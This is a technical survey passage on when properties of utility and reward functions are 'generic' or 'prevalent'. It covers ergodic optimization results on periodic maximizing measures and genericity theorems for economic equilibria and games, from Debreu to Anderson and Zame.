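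Prevalence does support one kind of probability claim. If p is the random perturbation in the definition, then adding an independent copy of p to any random function produces a function that has the property with probability one. In n dimensions, noise with a density works for every property that fails only on a null set. In a function space, the noise has to suit the property. In the ℓ² example, adding a random multiple of (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) makes the sum diverge with probability one if the multiplier has a density. Adding a second independent draw from the original distribution leaves the sum convergent. A prevalence theorem about goals therefore gives a probability only when the process that produces the goals adds the right kind of noise.

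Hunt and colleagues also suggest assigning fractions to sets that are neither shy nor prevalent. For a random p, consider the lowest and highest probability, over all f, that f + p lies in S. If suitable choices of p bring both arbitrarily close to a single number, that number is the *relative prevalence* of S. For example, the functions whose integral has a fractional part below 0.3 have relative prevalence 0.3, since taking p to be a uniform random constant between 0 and 1 gives this probability for every f.

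This approach doesn't work for preferences, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose a condition on preferences, such as preferring the whole cake to none, holds throughout one ball of utility functions and fails throughout another. We can scale up either ball until all the values of p fit inside a shifted copy of it. So for any p, some f is certain to satisfy the condition after the perturbation, and another is certain to violate it. The lowest probability is always 0 and the highest is always 1, so the condition has no relative prevalence.

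## Dependence on the chosen topology

Whether a property is generic depends on which functions count as close. With finitely many outcomes, this choice hardly matters, because every norm on a finite-dimensional space gives the same open sets. Spaces of curves have several natural distances with different open sets, so a property can be generic under one and negligible under another.

### What counts as a small change

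The largest-gap distance from the earlier sections is called the *uniform* distance. For *Lipschitz* functions, whose steepness has a finite bound, the *Lipschitz* distance between two functions is the uniform distance plus the steepest slope between any two points on the graph of their difference. For C^k functions, which have k continuous derivatives, the *C^k* distance instead adds the largest gaps between the two functions' first k derivatives.

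Adding sin(1000x)/1000 to a smooth utility curve changes its value by at most 0.001, its slope by up to 1, and its second derivative by up to 1,000. The new curve is therefore 0.001 from the old one in uniform distance, about 1 in Lipschitz or C¹ distance, and about 1,000 in C² distance.

Each distance needs a suitable space of functions. The C² curves are not complete under the uniform distance, since ripples can add up to a curve with no slope anywhere. For each n, the C² curves with second derivatives between −n and n form a closed set. Adding a tiny ripple can move any curve out of this set, so it is nowhere dense. The union of these sets over all n is the whole space. Every set of C² curves is therefore both meager and comeager, as with sets of rationals in the first section, so "generic" does not distinguish one set from another. This is why changing the topology usually means changing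 the space of functions too. Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Maximizing Families and Typical Periodic Optimization for Almost Additive Sequences*, likewise point out that "open", "dense" and "typical" have no definite meaning until one fixes the space and its norm.

### How a finer topology reverses a verdict

One topology is *finer* than another if it has all of the other's open sets and some more. In a finer topology, more sets are open but fewer may be dense. Genericity requires both, so switching to a finer topology can make a property generic or stop it from being generic.

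For example, the utility curves with positive slope everywhere form an open set in C¹. The curve u(x) = x keeps a positive slope after any change whose own slope stays below 1 in size, so the set contains a ball in C¹. Under the uniform distance, adding sin(2000x)/1000 moves this curve by at most 0.001 but changes its slope to 1 + 2cos(2000x), which is negative in places. Every increasing curve has curves arbitrarily close to it in this distance that are not increasing, and they remain so after any small enough further change. Increasing curves are therefore nowhere dense among the continuous curves.

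Differentiability depends on the space in a similar way. Banach proved, as mentioned in an earlier section, that a generic continuous function has no slope at any point. To prove this, let E_n be the set of functions f that have some point x with |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ n|y − x| for all y. Any function with a slope at some point belongs to some E_n. Each E_n is closed under the uniform distance. It is also nowhere dense, because we can approximate any continuous function by a piecewise linear one, then add a very low zigzag with very steep sides to get a function outside E_n.

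In C¹, by contrast, every curve has a slope everywhere. A C¹ curve is determined by its starting value and its slope, and the slope can be any continuous function. The slope of a generic C¹ curve is therefore a generic continuous function, so the curve has no second derivative anywhere. An agent with a generic C¹ utility has a marginal utility at every share of cake but no Arrow–Pratt risk aversion, a standard measure computed from the ratio of the second derivative to the first. For the same reason, a generic C² utility has no third derivative anywhere, and in general a generic function is roughly as rough as its space allows.

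The critical points of a curve, where its slope is zero, show a complete reversal. A critical point is *non-degenerate* if the second derivative there is not zero, and such points are isolated from each other. In C², the curves with only non-degenerate critical points form an open and dense set:

- The set is open because |f′| + |f″| has a positive minimum for every such curve. A change smaller than this minimum in C² distance can't make f′ and f″ zero at the same point.
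- The set is dense by Sard's theorem. For almost every number c, the slope f′ takes the value c only at points where f″ is not zero, so f(x) − cx has only non-degenerate critical points. We can choose c as small as we like.

The second argument also shows that the multiples of x form a probe, so the property is prevalent as well as generic. Almost every C² curve therefore has finitely many critical points.

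A generic C¹ curve has either no critical points or uncountably many. If a continuous slope changes sign across an interval, an arbitrarily small change makes it cross zero at least three times there, and those crossings survive any small enough further change. Applying this to every interval with rational endpoints gives countably many open dense conditions. Countably many more exclude slopes that touch zero without crossing it. Together, these conditions ensure that no critical point is isolated. The set of critical points is also closed, so it is uncountable unless it is empty.

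### The best motion of a chaotic system

*Ergodic optimization* provides a well-studied case of the same conflict. A continuous map T on a compact space of states moves each state x to T(x), and a function f gives the reward at each state. A run starting at x yields the rewards f(x), f(T(x)), f(T(T(x))) and so on, and ergodic optimization studies which runs have the highest long-run average. The setting resembles that of the average-reward agents in an earlier section, except that there are infinitely many states, so reward functions form an infinite-dimensional space.

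An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over the states that stays the same when every state moves one step. It describes how a run can divide its long-run time among the states. A run that repeats every n steps has a *periodic* invariant measure, which gives probability 1/n to each of the n states. A *maximizing measure* for f is an invariant measure with the highest average value of f. At least one exists for every continuous f, and its average equals the highest long-run average of f along any run (Jenkinson 2017, *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems*).

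The simplest examples use infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and the map is the *shift*, which deletes the first digit. *Ergodic optimization, zero temperature limits and the Max-Plus algebra* (Baraviera, Leplaideur and Lopes, 2013) defines the distance between two sequences that share exactly their first n digits as 1/2^n. The shift therefore doubles the distance between any two sequences with the same first digit, which makes the system chaotic.

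In one of Jenkinson's examples, the reward depends only on the first two digits:

| First two digits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | θ | −1 |

In the long run, 01 and 10 occur equally often, because every block of 1s that starts must end before the next one can start. If r is the frequency of each and s is the frequency of 11, the average reward is (1 + θ)r − s. The frequency r is at most 1/2, so the best motion depends on θ as follows:

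- If θ is greater than −1, the best motion is 010101..., which has r = 1/2 and s = 0 and earns (1 + θ)/2.
- If θ is less than −1, the best motion is 000..., which earns 0.
- If θ = −1, every motion in which 11 has frequency zero is optimal, and infinitely many of these are not periodic.

The tie at θ = −1 is null and nowhere dense, like the ties between policies in a finite Markov decision process.

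A harder example uses the map that doubles a position x on a circle of length 1 and drops the whole-number part, which is again the shift when x is written in binary. The reward is cos 2π(x − θ), so it peaks at the position θ. With θ = 0, the best motion stays at 0 and earns 1. With θ = 1/4, the best motion cycles through 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 and earns about 0.484 on average, whereas the cycle through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 earns 0.441.

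Thierry Bousch proved that every θ has exactly one maximizing measure, which is periodic for almost every θ and for an open dense set of θ. The set of exceptions is uncountable, since there is exactly one for each irrational rotation number, but it has Hausdorff dimension zero. Measure and category agree here, as they usually do in a family with finitely many parameters.

### Continuous and Lipschitz rewards

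In every function space in this section, a generic f has a single maximizing measure. This is true of any complete space of continuous functions that is dense among all continuous functions and has a topology at least as fine as the uniform one. Morris (2020), in *Prevalent uniqueness in ergodic optimisation*, proved the same for prevalent f. For any f and g, let β(t) be the highest long-run average of f + tg. β is a maximum of functions linear in t, so it is convex and differentiable at almost every t. Morris shows that the derivative exists exactly when all maximizing measures of f + tg give g the same average, so the multiples of g are a probe for that property. Applying this to a countable dense set of functions g shows that a prevalent f has only one maximizing measure.

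Whether the best motion is periodic depends on the topology. Suppose the reward for a sequence of 0s and 1s is minus its distance from 000..., so that a sequence starting with 1 earns −1, one starting with 01 earns −1/2, and one starting with 001 earns −1/4. The best motion is 000..., which earns 0.

Another motion has a single 1 in every block of 1,000 digits. Its losses over each block add up to less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so its average reward is above −0.002. We can add a bonus of 0.01 for every sequence with a 1 among its first 1,000 digits. The bonus is continuous and changes the reward by at most 0.01 at any point. It applies to this motion at every step, raising the average reward above 0.008, while the average for 000... stays at 0. A periodic optimum can therefore stop being optimal after a small uniform change to the reward.

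The bonus is a large change in the Lipschitz distance, because it jumps by 0.01 between 000... and a sequence only 1/2^999 away, which makes its steepness above 10^298. If we instead change the reward by a function h with steepness L less than 1, then at a sequence a distance d from 000..., the penalty is d, and h can exceed its value at 000... by at most Ld, which is less than d. The sequence 000... therefore still has the highest reward, and staying there remains the only best motion. Researchers call this the *locking property*, meaning that f has a unique maximizing measure, which is periodic and is the same for every function close enough to f in the Lipschitz distance.

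For generic continuous f, the maximizing measure is not periodic. Bousch and Jenkinson proved that it gives positive probability to every region of the space. Brémont proved that it has zero entropy, which means roughly that the number of different patterns of length n in the motion grows more slowly than exponentially in n. Ian Morris later derived both results from the general principle that the maximizing measure of a generic continuous function has every property that is generic among the invariant measures. Non-periodicity is one such property, because the periodic measures are dense but meager among the invariant measures. These results hold for *expanding* maps, which push nearby states apart by at least a fixed factor, and for some related systems.

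Jenkinson calls the result about visiting every region the most surprising part. At the time of the survey, nobody had explicitly constructed a continuous f with a unique maximizing measure of this kind for such a system, although generic functions have one.

Gonzalo Contreras proved in 2016 that, for generic Lipschitz f, the best motion of an expanding system is periodic. A function is locked if its best motion is periodic and stays the best under small Lipschitz changes to the function. Locked functions therefore form an open set, and the hard part is to show that they are dense. Ian Morris had already shown that the Lipschitz functions whose maximizing measures have positive entropy form a meager set, so the best motion typically has zero entropy. Such a motion must at some point return very close to an earlier state, compared with the distances between the states it visits in between.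 Closing this loop gives a periodic motion that is nearly as good, and adding a small penalty for straying from the loop makes it the best.

Gao and Gao (2024) explain in *On ergodic optimization for unimodal maps* that, for any Lipschitz f and any ε > 0, some periodic orbit becomes the unique optimum when we subtract from f a penalty of ε times the distance to that orbit. They also show that if a periodic orbit is already optimal for f, subtracting such a penalty locks it, meaning that it stays optimal under all small enough Lipschitz changes.

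A small change can still undo locking when the best motion has a long period. For the doubling map on the circle, a result of Bousch implies that if the best motion has period N above 12, some change to the reward with steepness at most 12/(N − 12) makes that motion no longer optimal. For a period of 1,212, a steepness of 0.01 is enough.

These theorems don't contradict each other, because a generic continuous function is not Lipschitz. For each n, the functions whose absolute value and Lipschitz constant are at most n form a compact set, which is shy and nowhere dense among the continuous functions. The Lipschitz functions are a countable union of such sets, so they are shy and meager. The theorem about continuous f therefore implies nothing about the functions in Contreras's theorem.

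### The Hunt–Ott conjecture

In 1996 Brian Hunt and Edward Ott reported computer experiments in which the best motion of a chaotic system was almost always periodic. They conjectured that, for a typical chaotic system and a smooth reward function with finitely many parameters, the best motion is periodic except on a set of parameters with zero volume. Yuan and Hunt proposed a topological version of this probabilistic conjecture in 1999, and progress on it was faster. Most work on the probabilistic version has used prevalence in a function space instead of finite-parameter families.

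The first such theorems required rewards that hardly depend on distant digits. Suppose two sequences that first differ at digit n are a distance a_n apart. A reward function with steepness 1 can change by at most a_n when we alter digits from the n-th onwards. Bochi and Zhang (2016) proved that periodic optimization is prevalent on sequences of 0s and 1s if a_(n+1)/a_n is at most a constant times 2^(−2^(n+2)). Ding, Li and Zhang (2023), in *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, weakened this bound to a constant times θ^n, for some θ below 1/4. The standard distance has a_n = λ^n for some λ below 1, so its ratio is constant.

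The differences are large. If a_0 and the constants are all 1, then a_10 is 2^−4092 at the limit of Bochi and Zhang's condition. With θ = 1/5, Ding and colleagues' condition allows a_10 to be about 3 × 10^−32. With the standard distance and θ = 1/2, a_10 is about 0.001.

Gao and Shen (2022), in *Low complexity of optimizing measures over an expanding circle map*, proved that if an expanding map of the circle and the reward are both real-analytic, every maximizing measure has zero entropy, unless all motions earn the same average reward. The theorem applies to each such reward individually, so it needs neither "generic" nor "almost every". Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025), in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*, then proved that periodic optimization is prevalent among smooth rewards when the expanding map is analytic.

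*Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (Hao, Koval and Li, 2026) proves that locking is prevalent among Lipschitz functions with the standard distance. The theorem covers every *shift of finite type*, meaning the set of all sequences that avoid some finite list of forbidden words. Locking is also generic, because prevalent sets are dense and the locked functions form an open set.

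The proof adds a random function to f. For each finite word, it draws an independent bonus and applies it to all sequences that start with that word. The bonuses for longer words shrink quickly enough that the possible random functions form a compact set. Hao and colleagues then show that, for any f, the perturbed function is locked with probability one. They sort periodic orbits by their period and by their *gap*, the smallest distance between two states of the orbit. For each type, they show that with high probability either the perturbed function is locked or no orbit of that type is the best one with a gap above a chosen size:

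- For exponentially long orbits, they first prove that zero entropy is prevalent. This lets them restrict attention to sets of sequences with few different patterns, where a very long orbit can't avoid nearly repeating itself, so it can't have a large gap.
- For orbits of medium length, suppose that one half uses a certain word more often than the other half. The random bonuses will then almost certainly make one of the halves better than the other. Closing up the better half gives a new orbit that beats the original. The best orbit must therefore use each word at nearly the same rate throughout, and a counting argument shows that such orbits can't be this long.
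- A short orbit with a small gap almost returns to an earlier state. It can be cut there into shorter orbits that together earn almost the same average. For example, an orbit that repeats 1020202010... style fragments can split wherever the same word recurs. Repeated cutting leads to a nearly optimal orbit that uses words at different rates from the original, which the random bonuses make unlikely.
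- Short orbits with a large gap, such as 0101..., are few. The random bonuses separate their averages, so one of them usually wins by enough to be locked.

This doesn't settle the original conjecture about finite-parameter families, because a particular family can lie entirely inside a shy set. For instance, adding different constants to the reward with θ = −1 in the two-digit example gives a one-parameter family in which every member has a tie.

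### Where periodic optimization fails

Periodic optimization can also fail for Lipschitz functions if the system has a different structure. In *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) construct the first known shift spaces where Contreras's theorem fails even though the periodic measures are dense among the invariant measures. They also extend the theorem to every *sofic* shift, which consists of the label sequences read along paths in a finite graph with labelled arrows.

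The construction starts from a set Z of sequences that contains no periodic sequence and has only one invariant measure, such as the Morse shift. It then forms a larger space by inserting a new symbol between certain blocks from Z. The permitted blocks are sparse enough that the measure on Z is the unique optimum for every function in an open set of Lipschitz functions. Every periodic sequence in the larger space uses the new symbol, so no periodic motion is optimal for these functions. Periodic optimization is therefore neither generic nor prevalent among Lipschitz functions on this space.

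The main results are as follows:

| Reward functions and system | Notion | Best motion |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, expanding maps | Generic | Unique, visits every region, not periodic (Bousch and Jenkinson, Brémont, Morris) |
| Lipschitz, expanding maps | Generic | Unique and periodic (Contreras) |
| Lipschitz with very fast decay, sequences of 0s and 1s | Prevalent | Unique and periodic (Bochi and Zhang; Ding and colleagues) |
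| Smooth, analytic expanding circle maps | Prevalent | Unique and periodic (Gao, Shen and Zhang) |
| Lipschitz with the standard distance, shifts of finite type | Prevalent and generic | Unique and periodic (Hao and colleagues) |
| Lipschitz, certain other shift spaces | Holds on an open set | Unique but not periodic (Huang and colleagues) |

Some theorems combine two notions of "almost all". Gao and Gao study the maps ax(1 − x) on the unit interval, which are chaotic for many values of a between about 3.57 and 4. For almost every a in this range, the best motion is periodic for generic Lipschitz f. Here "almost every" means that the exceptional values of a have total length zero, and "generic" refers to the Lipschitz topology.

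Whether a property is generic also depends on which object varies. Jenkinson reports a theorem that fixes the function f and varies the map among the homeomorphisms of a compact connected manifold of dimension at least 2. If f is continuous and not constant on any open region, a generic map has no periodic maximizing measure.

### Choosing a topology for utilities

A topology is appropriate for a claim about utilities if it treats as small the errors and variations that occur in practice and make little difference to the question. The uniform distance suits questions about how much an agent gains or loses. If two utility functions differ by at most ε everywhere, the expected utility of every lottery differs by at most ε, so any preference with a margin above 2ε stays the same. Likewise, changing a reward function by at most ε everywhere changes the highest achievable long-run average reward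 by at most ε.

The theorem about generic continuous rewards rules out periodic motions that are exactly optimal, but not ones that are almost as good, which limits its practical meaning. Where periodic measures are dense, as they are for expanding systems like the shift, some periodic motion comes within any given ε of the best average.

The C¹ distance is more suitable when an agent improves its choice in small steps. Suppose an agent buys a share x of a cake at a price of 1 per cake and has utility 2x − x². Its net gain, x − x², has a single peak of 0.25 at x = 1/2. Adding the ripple sin(1000x)/1000 changes every utility by at most 0.001 but gives the net gain more than 300 critical points, about half of them peaks. An agent that compares all shares still chooses one within 0.05 of x = 1/2. An agent that makes only tiny improvements can get stuck near x = 0.1, where the net gain is about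 0.09. Utilities that are close in C¹ distance can't differ by such a ripple, because its slope reaches 1.

A Lipschitz distance requires a distance between outcomes. Shares of a cake have an obvious one, but the outcomes of getting coffee, getting tea and getting nothing do not. Even for sequences of digits, the prevalence theorems above needed different proofs for different distances. Someone who claims that a generic Lipschitz utility has some property must therefore also defend a view about which outcomes are similar.

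The Lipschitz distance also treats some intuitively tiny changes as large. Many models of loss aversion give utility a kink at the agent's current holdings. The curves |x − 0.5| and |x − 0.501| never differ by more than 0.001, but between their kinks their slopes differ by 2. However close together two such kinks are, the Lipschitz distance between the curves stays above 2. The same problem arises when a neural network with ReLU activations computes a reward function. A small error in the weights can move a kink, which changes the function only slightly in the uniform distance but can change it a lot in the Lipschitz distance. With smooth activations, small errors in the weights also produce small changes in the derivatives on any bounded set of inputs, so a C^k distance suits those networks better.

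## Generic economies from Debreu to Anderson and Zame

Around 1970, economists began to ask how many lists of prices can balance supply and demand in a typical economy. At first they varied only finitely many numbers, so "typical" could mean all economies except a set of zero volume. When they let preferences vary as well, they had to choose a notion of size in a function space.

### Exchange economies

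In an *exchange economy*, nobody produces anything, and each consumer starts with an *endowment*, a list of how much of each good they own. At given prices, a consumer's wealth is the value of their endowment, and their *demand* is the bundle they would buy with that wealth. An *equilibrium* is a list of prices at which total demand for each good equals its total supply. Only the ratios between prices matter, so with two goods a single number, the ratio of the two prices, describes an equilibrium.

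Suppose Ann owns ten left shoes, Bob owns ten right shoes, and both care only about complete pairs. If a left shoe costs p right shoes, a pair costs 1 + p right shoes, so Ann can afford 10p/(1 + p) pairs and Bob 10/(1 + p). These add up to 10 for every p, so every positive price is an equilibrium. Ann could end up with one pair or with nine, and nothing in the model favors either outcome. We also can't use it to predict the effect of a tax, because there is no particular equilibrium to compare with the new one.

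*Quadratic Concavity and Determinacy of Equilibrium* (Shannon and Zame, 1999) uses goods of this kind as a simple example of indeterminacy. Its other example is a pair of goods that both consumers regard as perfect substitutes. The relative price must then be 1, but many ways of dividing the goods are equilibria at that price.

### Debreu's theorem

In *Economies with a finite set of equilibria* (1970, reprinted as Debreu 2013), Gérard Debreu argued that a model with several equilibria can still explain prices if each equilibrium is isolated from the others. When the equilibria form a compact set, as they commonly do, isolation implies that there are finitely many.

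Debreu fixed the consumers' demand functions and varied their endowments, which he took to be strictly positive. He assumed that demand is continuously differentiable and that at least one consumer's demand grows without limit as the price of any good falls to zero relative to the others. (Ann and Bob don't satisfy the second assumption, since neither wants extra left shoes even for free.) Under these assumptions, all endowments outside a closed null set give finitely many equilibria. Debreu wanted the set to be closed because a null set can be dense, in which case every economy would have arbitrarily close neighbours with infinitely many equilibria.

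Hazewinkel (1972) sets out the proof in *A Complement to a Paper of Debreu*. With ℓ goods and m consumers, an economy is a list of ℓm numbers. Debreu defines a map F whose inputs are also ℓm numbers: the prices (ℓ − 1 numbers after normalisation), the first consumer's wealth, and everyone else's endowments. F leaves the other endowments unchanged and gives the first consumer whatever endowment makes supply equal demand. The equilibria of an economy then correspond one to one with the inputs that F maps to it.

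Economists call an economy *regular* if it is a regular value of F and *critical* otherwise. By Sard's theorem, the critical economies form a null set. The inverse function theorem shows that each input mapped to a regular economy is isolated, and the assumption about demand keeps these inputs within a compact set, so there are finitely many. The same assumption makes the set of critical economies closed.

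### A regular and a critical economy

Suppose Ann and Bob now trade coffee and tea. Ann's utility from x coffees and y teas is −125/x² − 1/y², so she cares mostly about coffee, and Bob's is −1/x² − 125/y². Ann owns 55 coffees and b teas, and Bob owns 1 coffee and 55 teas. If we write the price of a coffee as s³ teas, Ann buys s/5 teas for each coffee and Bob buys 5s. Supply equals demand exactly when

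b = (16s³ − 55s² + 56s − 11)/(s² + 5).

The equilibria are therefore the points where the curve on the right has height b. As s increases, the curve rises to a peak of about 1.229, falls to a trough of about 0.438, and then keeps rising.

| Ann's tea | Equilibrium prices of coffee, in teas | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8, 1 and 8 | Regular |
| About 1.229 | About 0.37 and 9.0 | Critical |
| 2 | About 11.8 | Regular |

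If Ann starts with one tea, she ends up with 35 coffees and 3.5 teas at the lowest equilibrium price, and with 52.5 coffees and 21 teas at the highest. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, but a slight change in b moves each equilibrium only slightly. At the critical value, two equilibria merge at the peak of the curve. If Ann has slightly more tea than that, both disappear, and a price that was near 0.37 must jump to about 9.

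The only critical values of b are the heights of the peak and the trough. If all four endowments vary, the critical economies are those for which a cubic equation in s has a repeated root. They satisfy a polynomial equation in the endowments, so they form a null, nowhere dense set. Even the critical economies in this example have finitely many equilibria, so Debreu's exceptional set can be larger than it needs to be.

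### Varying preferences

Hazewinkel asks whether Debreu's theorem still holds when demand functions vary too, partly because nobody knows them exactly. He notes that the space of demand functions has no natural measure but has several fairly natural topologies. He therefore restates the theorem as a claim about open dense sets, which makes sense for both endowments and demand functions.

Applying the theorem to each demand function separately is not enough, as a simple example from Hazewinkel shows. Hazewinkel removes from the plane every point (r/s, k/s), where r/s is a fraction in lowest terms and k is an integer. The remaining set is open and dense in every vertical line, but it contains no open ball because the removed points are dense in the plane. It is still comeager and has full measure, because only countably many points are missing.

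The strength of Hazewinkel's own result depends on the topology. The weakest one he considers treats two demand functions as close if their values and slopes are close on some compact set of prices and wealth levels, however much they differ near a price of zero. In this topology, the economies with finitely many equilibria contain a comeager set. In two finer topologies, which also control demand near the boundary, they contain an open dense set. *The Local Uniqueness of Equilibria* (Dierker and Dierker, 1972) also uses a very weak topology to prove density, but a strong one to prove that small changes to a regular economy do not change its number of equilibria.

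Andreu Mas-Colell's 1985 book *The Theory of General Economic Equilibrium* continued this tradition and became a standard reference for methods based on differentiability. *From Singularity Theory to Finiteness of Walrasian Equilibria*, by Castro, Dakhlia and Gothen, describes the results that followed. In 1991, Mas-Colell and Nachbar showed that there are countably many equilibria for a comeager set of one consumer's utility functions. They conjectured that the set could be made open and dense and the number of equilibria finite.

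Castro and colleagues prove a version of this using functions of *finite singularity type*. Such a function has isolated zeros, and near every point a change of coordinates reduces it to a polynomial. For example, the pair (xy, x²) is zero along the line x = 0, but adding y⁴ to the second entry leaves the origin as the only zero. An arbitrarily small change of this kind can give a critical economy finitely many equilibria while keeping it critical.

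*Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* extends the result to all positive prices in a finer topology, where the economies with finitely many equilibria contain an open dense set. The paper says this is better than a comeager set because, in measure spaces, the complement of an open dense set has measure zero. This is false, and fat Cantor sets are counterexamples, but the theorem doesn't depend on the remark.

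### Relative prevalence

Anderson and Zame (2001), in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, object that economists had used topological notions only because infinite-dimensional spaces have no Lebesgue measure. They find these notions "less compelling" than full measure and prefer prevalence. But the original form of prevalence doesn't suit most economic models, because the relevant parameters form a small part of a vector space.

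The increasing utility functions over shares of a cake, for example, are shy among the continuous functions (see the section on prevalence). The concave ones are also shy, and the multiples of a continuous, nowhere differentiable function g are a probe that shows this. If u + cg were concave for two different values of c, then g would be a multiple of the difference of two concave functions, which is differentiable at all but countably many points. So for each u, at most one value of c makes u + cg concave. Every subset of a shy set is shy, so the concave functions that have some property and those that lack it are both shy among the continuous functions, and the same holds for the increasing functions.

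The problem is less severe in C², where the curves with positive slope and negative second derivative form an open set. It returns with infinitely many goods. In ℓ², for instance, every list of nonnegative quantities is arbitrarily close to a list with a negative entry.

Anderson and Zame therefore measure size relative to a convex set C, such as the set of increasing concave utility functions. C must be complete under some distance that gives its usual topology. A Borel subset E of C is *finitely shy* in C if there is a finite-dimensional space V of functions that meets two conditions:

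- Some shifted copy of C meets V in a set of positive volume.
- Every shifted copy of E meets V in a set of volume zero.

The complement of E in C is then *finitely prevalent*. The first condition rules out the multiples of g, since no line in that direction contains more than one concave function.

The multiples of x², used earlier as a probe for indifference between a certain and a random share of a cake, also work as a probe in the set of increasing concave utility functions. The functions √x + cx² are increasing and concave for every c from −1/4 to 1/8, so the first condition holds. If the certain share is 0.4 of a cake, then by the earlier calculation exactly one value of c makes the agent indifferent, so indifference is finitely shy in this set.

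Finite shyness is easy to check, but a countable union of finitely shy sets need not be finitely shy. Anderson and Zame's second notion, *shyness relative to C*, fixes this by using random perturbations instead of a finite-dimensional space. A set E is shy relative to C if, for every point c of C and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a random point of the form c + δ(d − c), with d in C, that lies in every shifted copy of E with probability zero. It must also be possible to draw this random point from a compact set as close to c as we like. We can make these perturbations small without leaving C, so we can combine countably many of them, as in the proof for ordinary shy sets. *Relatively prevalent* sets are the complements in C of sets that are shy in this sense.

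In one application, Anderson and Zame recover the generic regularity of exchange economies in which some consumers own none of certain goods, as when a worker owns labour but no land. Debreu's theorem excludes these economies because it requires positive endowments, and the economies form a null set in the larger space that includes them. Anderson and Zame's other applications concern the existence of equilibrium in financial models, the core of cooperative games (the divisions of the gains that no group of players can improve on by itself), and games with a continuum of actions. Economists have since used the same definitions to decide which beliefs are generic among bidders in auctions.

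### Generic payoffs in games

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Anderson and Zame show that games with smooth payoffs and a continuum of actions generically have only finitely many Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

For two players, Sard's theorem explains most of this. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1, with payoffs u₁ and u₂. At an interior equilibrium, ∂u₁/∂x and ∂u₂/∂y are both zero. Adding cx to u₁ and dy to u₂ shifts these derivatives by c and d. For almost every pair (c, d), the shifted derivatives are both zero at only finitely many points.

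Anderson and Zame also show that equilibria other than those they call "vertex" equilibria are generically inefficient, meaning that some other pair of actions would be at least as good for both players and better for one. For interior equilibria, this follows from a further perturbation. Adding ey to u₁ changes how much player 1 benefits from player 2's action without affecting player 1's own incentives. For all but finitely many e, player 1's payoff then has a nonzero derivative in y at every interior equilibrium. A similar perturbation of u₂ gives the same result for player 2 and x. Each player can then make a small change that barely affects their own payoff but helps the other much more, so both gain if they make these changes together.

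When each player has finitely many actions, a game is a finite table of payoffs, and ordinary volume is enough to define "almost every" game. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every such table has finitely many equilibria, counting those in which players randomise. *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) extends this result to Markov perfect equilibria in games that move between finitely many states depending on the players' actions. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy depends only on the current state and is optimal from every state.

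Doraszelski and Escobar fix the states, actions, discount factors and transition probabilities, and vary each player's payoff in each state for each combination of actions. They call an equilibrium regular if the system of equations it solves has a matrix of derivatives with full rank. Once the value of future play is fixed, the players in each state face an ordinary one-shot game. The map from the payoffs of the dynamic game to those of the one-shot games is linear and invertible, so they can apply the transversality theorem.

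They find that the games whose equilibria are all regular form an open set of full measure. Almost every game therefore has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and small errors in estimating the payoffs move each equilibrium only slightly. With one player, the game is a Markov decision process. If two actions tie, every way of randomising between them is optimal, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The theorem therefore implies the earlier result that ties occur only on a set of measure zero.

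These theorems assume that every payoff can vary independently, which isn't possible in many games. Suppose a firm can enter a market or stay out, and the existing firm plans either to fight an entrant or to share the market. Staying out gives the first firm 1 and the existing firm 2, whatever the existing firm plans. Entering gives them 0 and 0 if they fight, and 2 and 1 if they share. The first firm is willing to stay out whenever the existing firm plans to fight with probability at least 1/2. If the first firm stays out, the existing firm never has to carry out its plan, so it is indifferent between all such probabilities, and there is a continuum of equilibria.

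The payoff table contains ties because, if the entrant stays out, the result is the same whatever the existing firm planned. Tables with these ties form a null set, but perturbing the entries separately would make the existing firm's profit depend on a plan it never used. Harsanyi's theorem is true but therefore has little relevance to games with this structure.

### Infinitely many goods

An economy has infinitely many goods if, for example, coffee on each future day counts as a separate good. Shannon and Zame explain that Debreu's method fails in such economies because consumers may be able to afford unlimited quantities at some prices, which leaves demand undefined, and because demand may not be smooth where it exists.

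They instead keep the number of consumers finite and consider a planner who maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Each list of weights determines a division of the goods and a list of prices. The division is an equilibrium if every consumer can exactly afford their share at those prices. With m consumers, this gives m − 1 independent equations in m − 1 independent weights, however many goods there are.

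To make these equations regular enough, Shannon and Zame assume *quadratic concavity*, which means that utility lies below its linear approximation by at least a constant times the squared distance from the point of approximation. This rules out perfect substitutes. Whether the assumption holds again depends on the choice of distance. If a consumer discounts the future, it fails for the largest-gap distance, because a one-unit change on a distant day hardly affects utility but still has a distance of 1. It holds on bounded sets if the distance discounts each day's squared difference at the same rate as utility, and the utility from each day's consumption is smooth and strictly concave.

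Riedel (2002), in *Generic Determinacy of Equilibria with Local Substitution*, extends the result to consumers who regard a good now and the same good a moment later as close substitutes. His probe adds a fraction tᵢ of the total endowment to consumer i's endowment, where the fractions can be negative and sum to zero, so the total stays fixed. Consumer i's budget balances when tᵢ equals the value of the planner's bundle for i minus the value of i's original endowment, all divided by the value of the total endowment. This quotient is a Lipschitz function of the planner's weights, and Sard's theorem also holds for Lipschitz functions between spaces of equal dimension. The equilibria are therefore isolated for almost every redistribution, and Riedel shows that there are finitely many.

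This result implies that if a government redistributes random fractions of the total endowment, and these fractions have a density, then with probability one the resulting economy has finitely many equilibria whenever the redistribution leaves everyone with a valid endowment.

For goods in ℓ², Suzuki's *Regular Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities* (2008) proves only the topological result that the regular economies contain a countable intersection of open dense sets. Suzuki's equations also have finitely many unknown weights, so Riedel's probe seems to give the measure-like version as well.

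### Rewards for compliance and rewards for accuracy

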